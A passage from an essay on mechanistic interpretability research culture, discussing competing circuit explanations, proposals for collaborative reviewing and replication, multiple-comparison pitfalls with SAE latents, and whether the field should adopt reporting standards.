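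Disagreements like this are less alarming if a network has no single correct description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists can explain a process by neurons firing or by the ion channels that make them fire, and neither explanation replaces the other. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The matrix and coset accounts can both be right, but they are not equally good. Cosets alone don't explain why each neuron uses only one kind of matrix, whereas the arrows explain both patterns.

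### Proposals for making results accumulate

Lan and colleagues propose a platform for what they call continuous collaborative reviewing. Researchers would post results that seldom become papers, such as failed replications, unfinished experiments and objections to a single plot. Others could comment on them or continue the work at any time, and the community would develop guidelines from recurring points. Lan and colleagues want to preserve results like the forum comment about the indirect-object circuit because few people would otherwise find them.

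The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that rely on it. This would help with the problem the critic raises, because when a technique failed a control, researchers could see which findings had no other support.

Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of a study that claims to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise heart attacks. The study measures success by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have little or no effect, so the central claim fails even though most of the experiment was sound.

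The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited them. They hope public profiles would let people build a reputation for reviewing. But a reputation on a new website would have to compete with the rewards for publishing papers, which Lan and colleagues think are much of the reason checking is neglected.

Second Look Research organises replications of AI safety and interpretability papers. Its replicators have faced incomplete code and settings that differ from the published ones. Once they have a working version, they can run it again when a new model comes out, usually for less than $5,000 per paper. For interpretability, this works mainly with open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. Some tests also become less informative, because newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment.

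Méloux and colleagues propose better statistics in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond because the neuroscientists had tested thousands of spots without correcting for chance. An SAE with 10,000 latents carries a similar risk. If researchers test every latent for a link with an irrelevant property and accept a 5% chance of a false positive each time, they should expect about 500 false positives.

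The proposal, as Lan and colleagues summarise it, is for researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, compare it with explicit alternatives and state how uncertain they are. This would have helped with the group networks, where the interventions could not distinguish the coset explanation from a rival. But researchers can only test a rival they have thought of, and neither of the first two research teams had thought of the arrows. Even a good statistical test may fail to rule out all but one explanation, since many circuits can fit the same behaviour.

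### The case for leaving a young field loosely regulated

Lan and colleagues think it was good for interpretability to start without fixed standards, because nobody knew what good practice was. They believe researchers now have enough experience to begin writing some. Barez and colleagues report that standards are still evolving, and that several recent papers call for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

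An early standard for SAEs could have done harm. In 2024, many researchers would probably have agreed to judge new designs by reconstruction error at a given L0. That standard would have rewarded absorption and counted against Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers discovered the problem partly because they were free to ignore the usual measure.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. One precedent they draw on is a biology standard that lists what researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Rules about reporting are safer than rules about which scores count. A requirement to publish code and repeat the training with several random seeds could have exposed the instability of latents sooner, without committing anyone to a particular idea of a good SAE. But training a large SAE several times is expensive,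 so small teams would find it hardest to comply.
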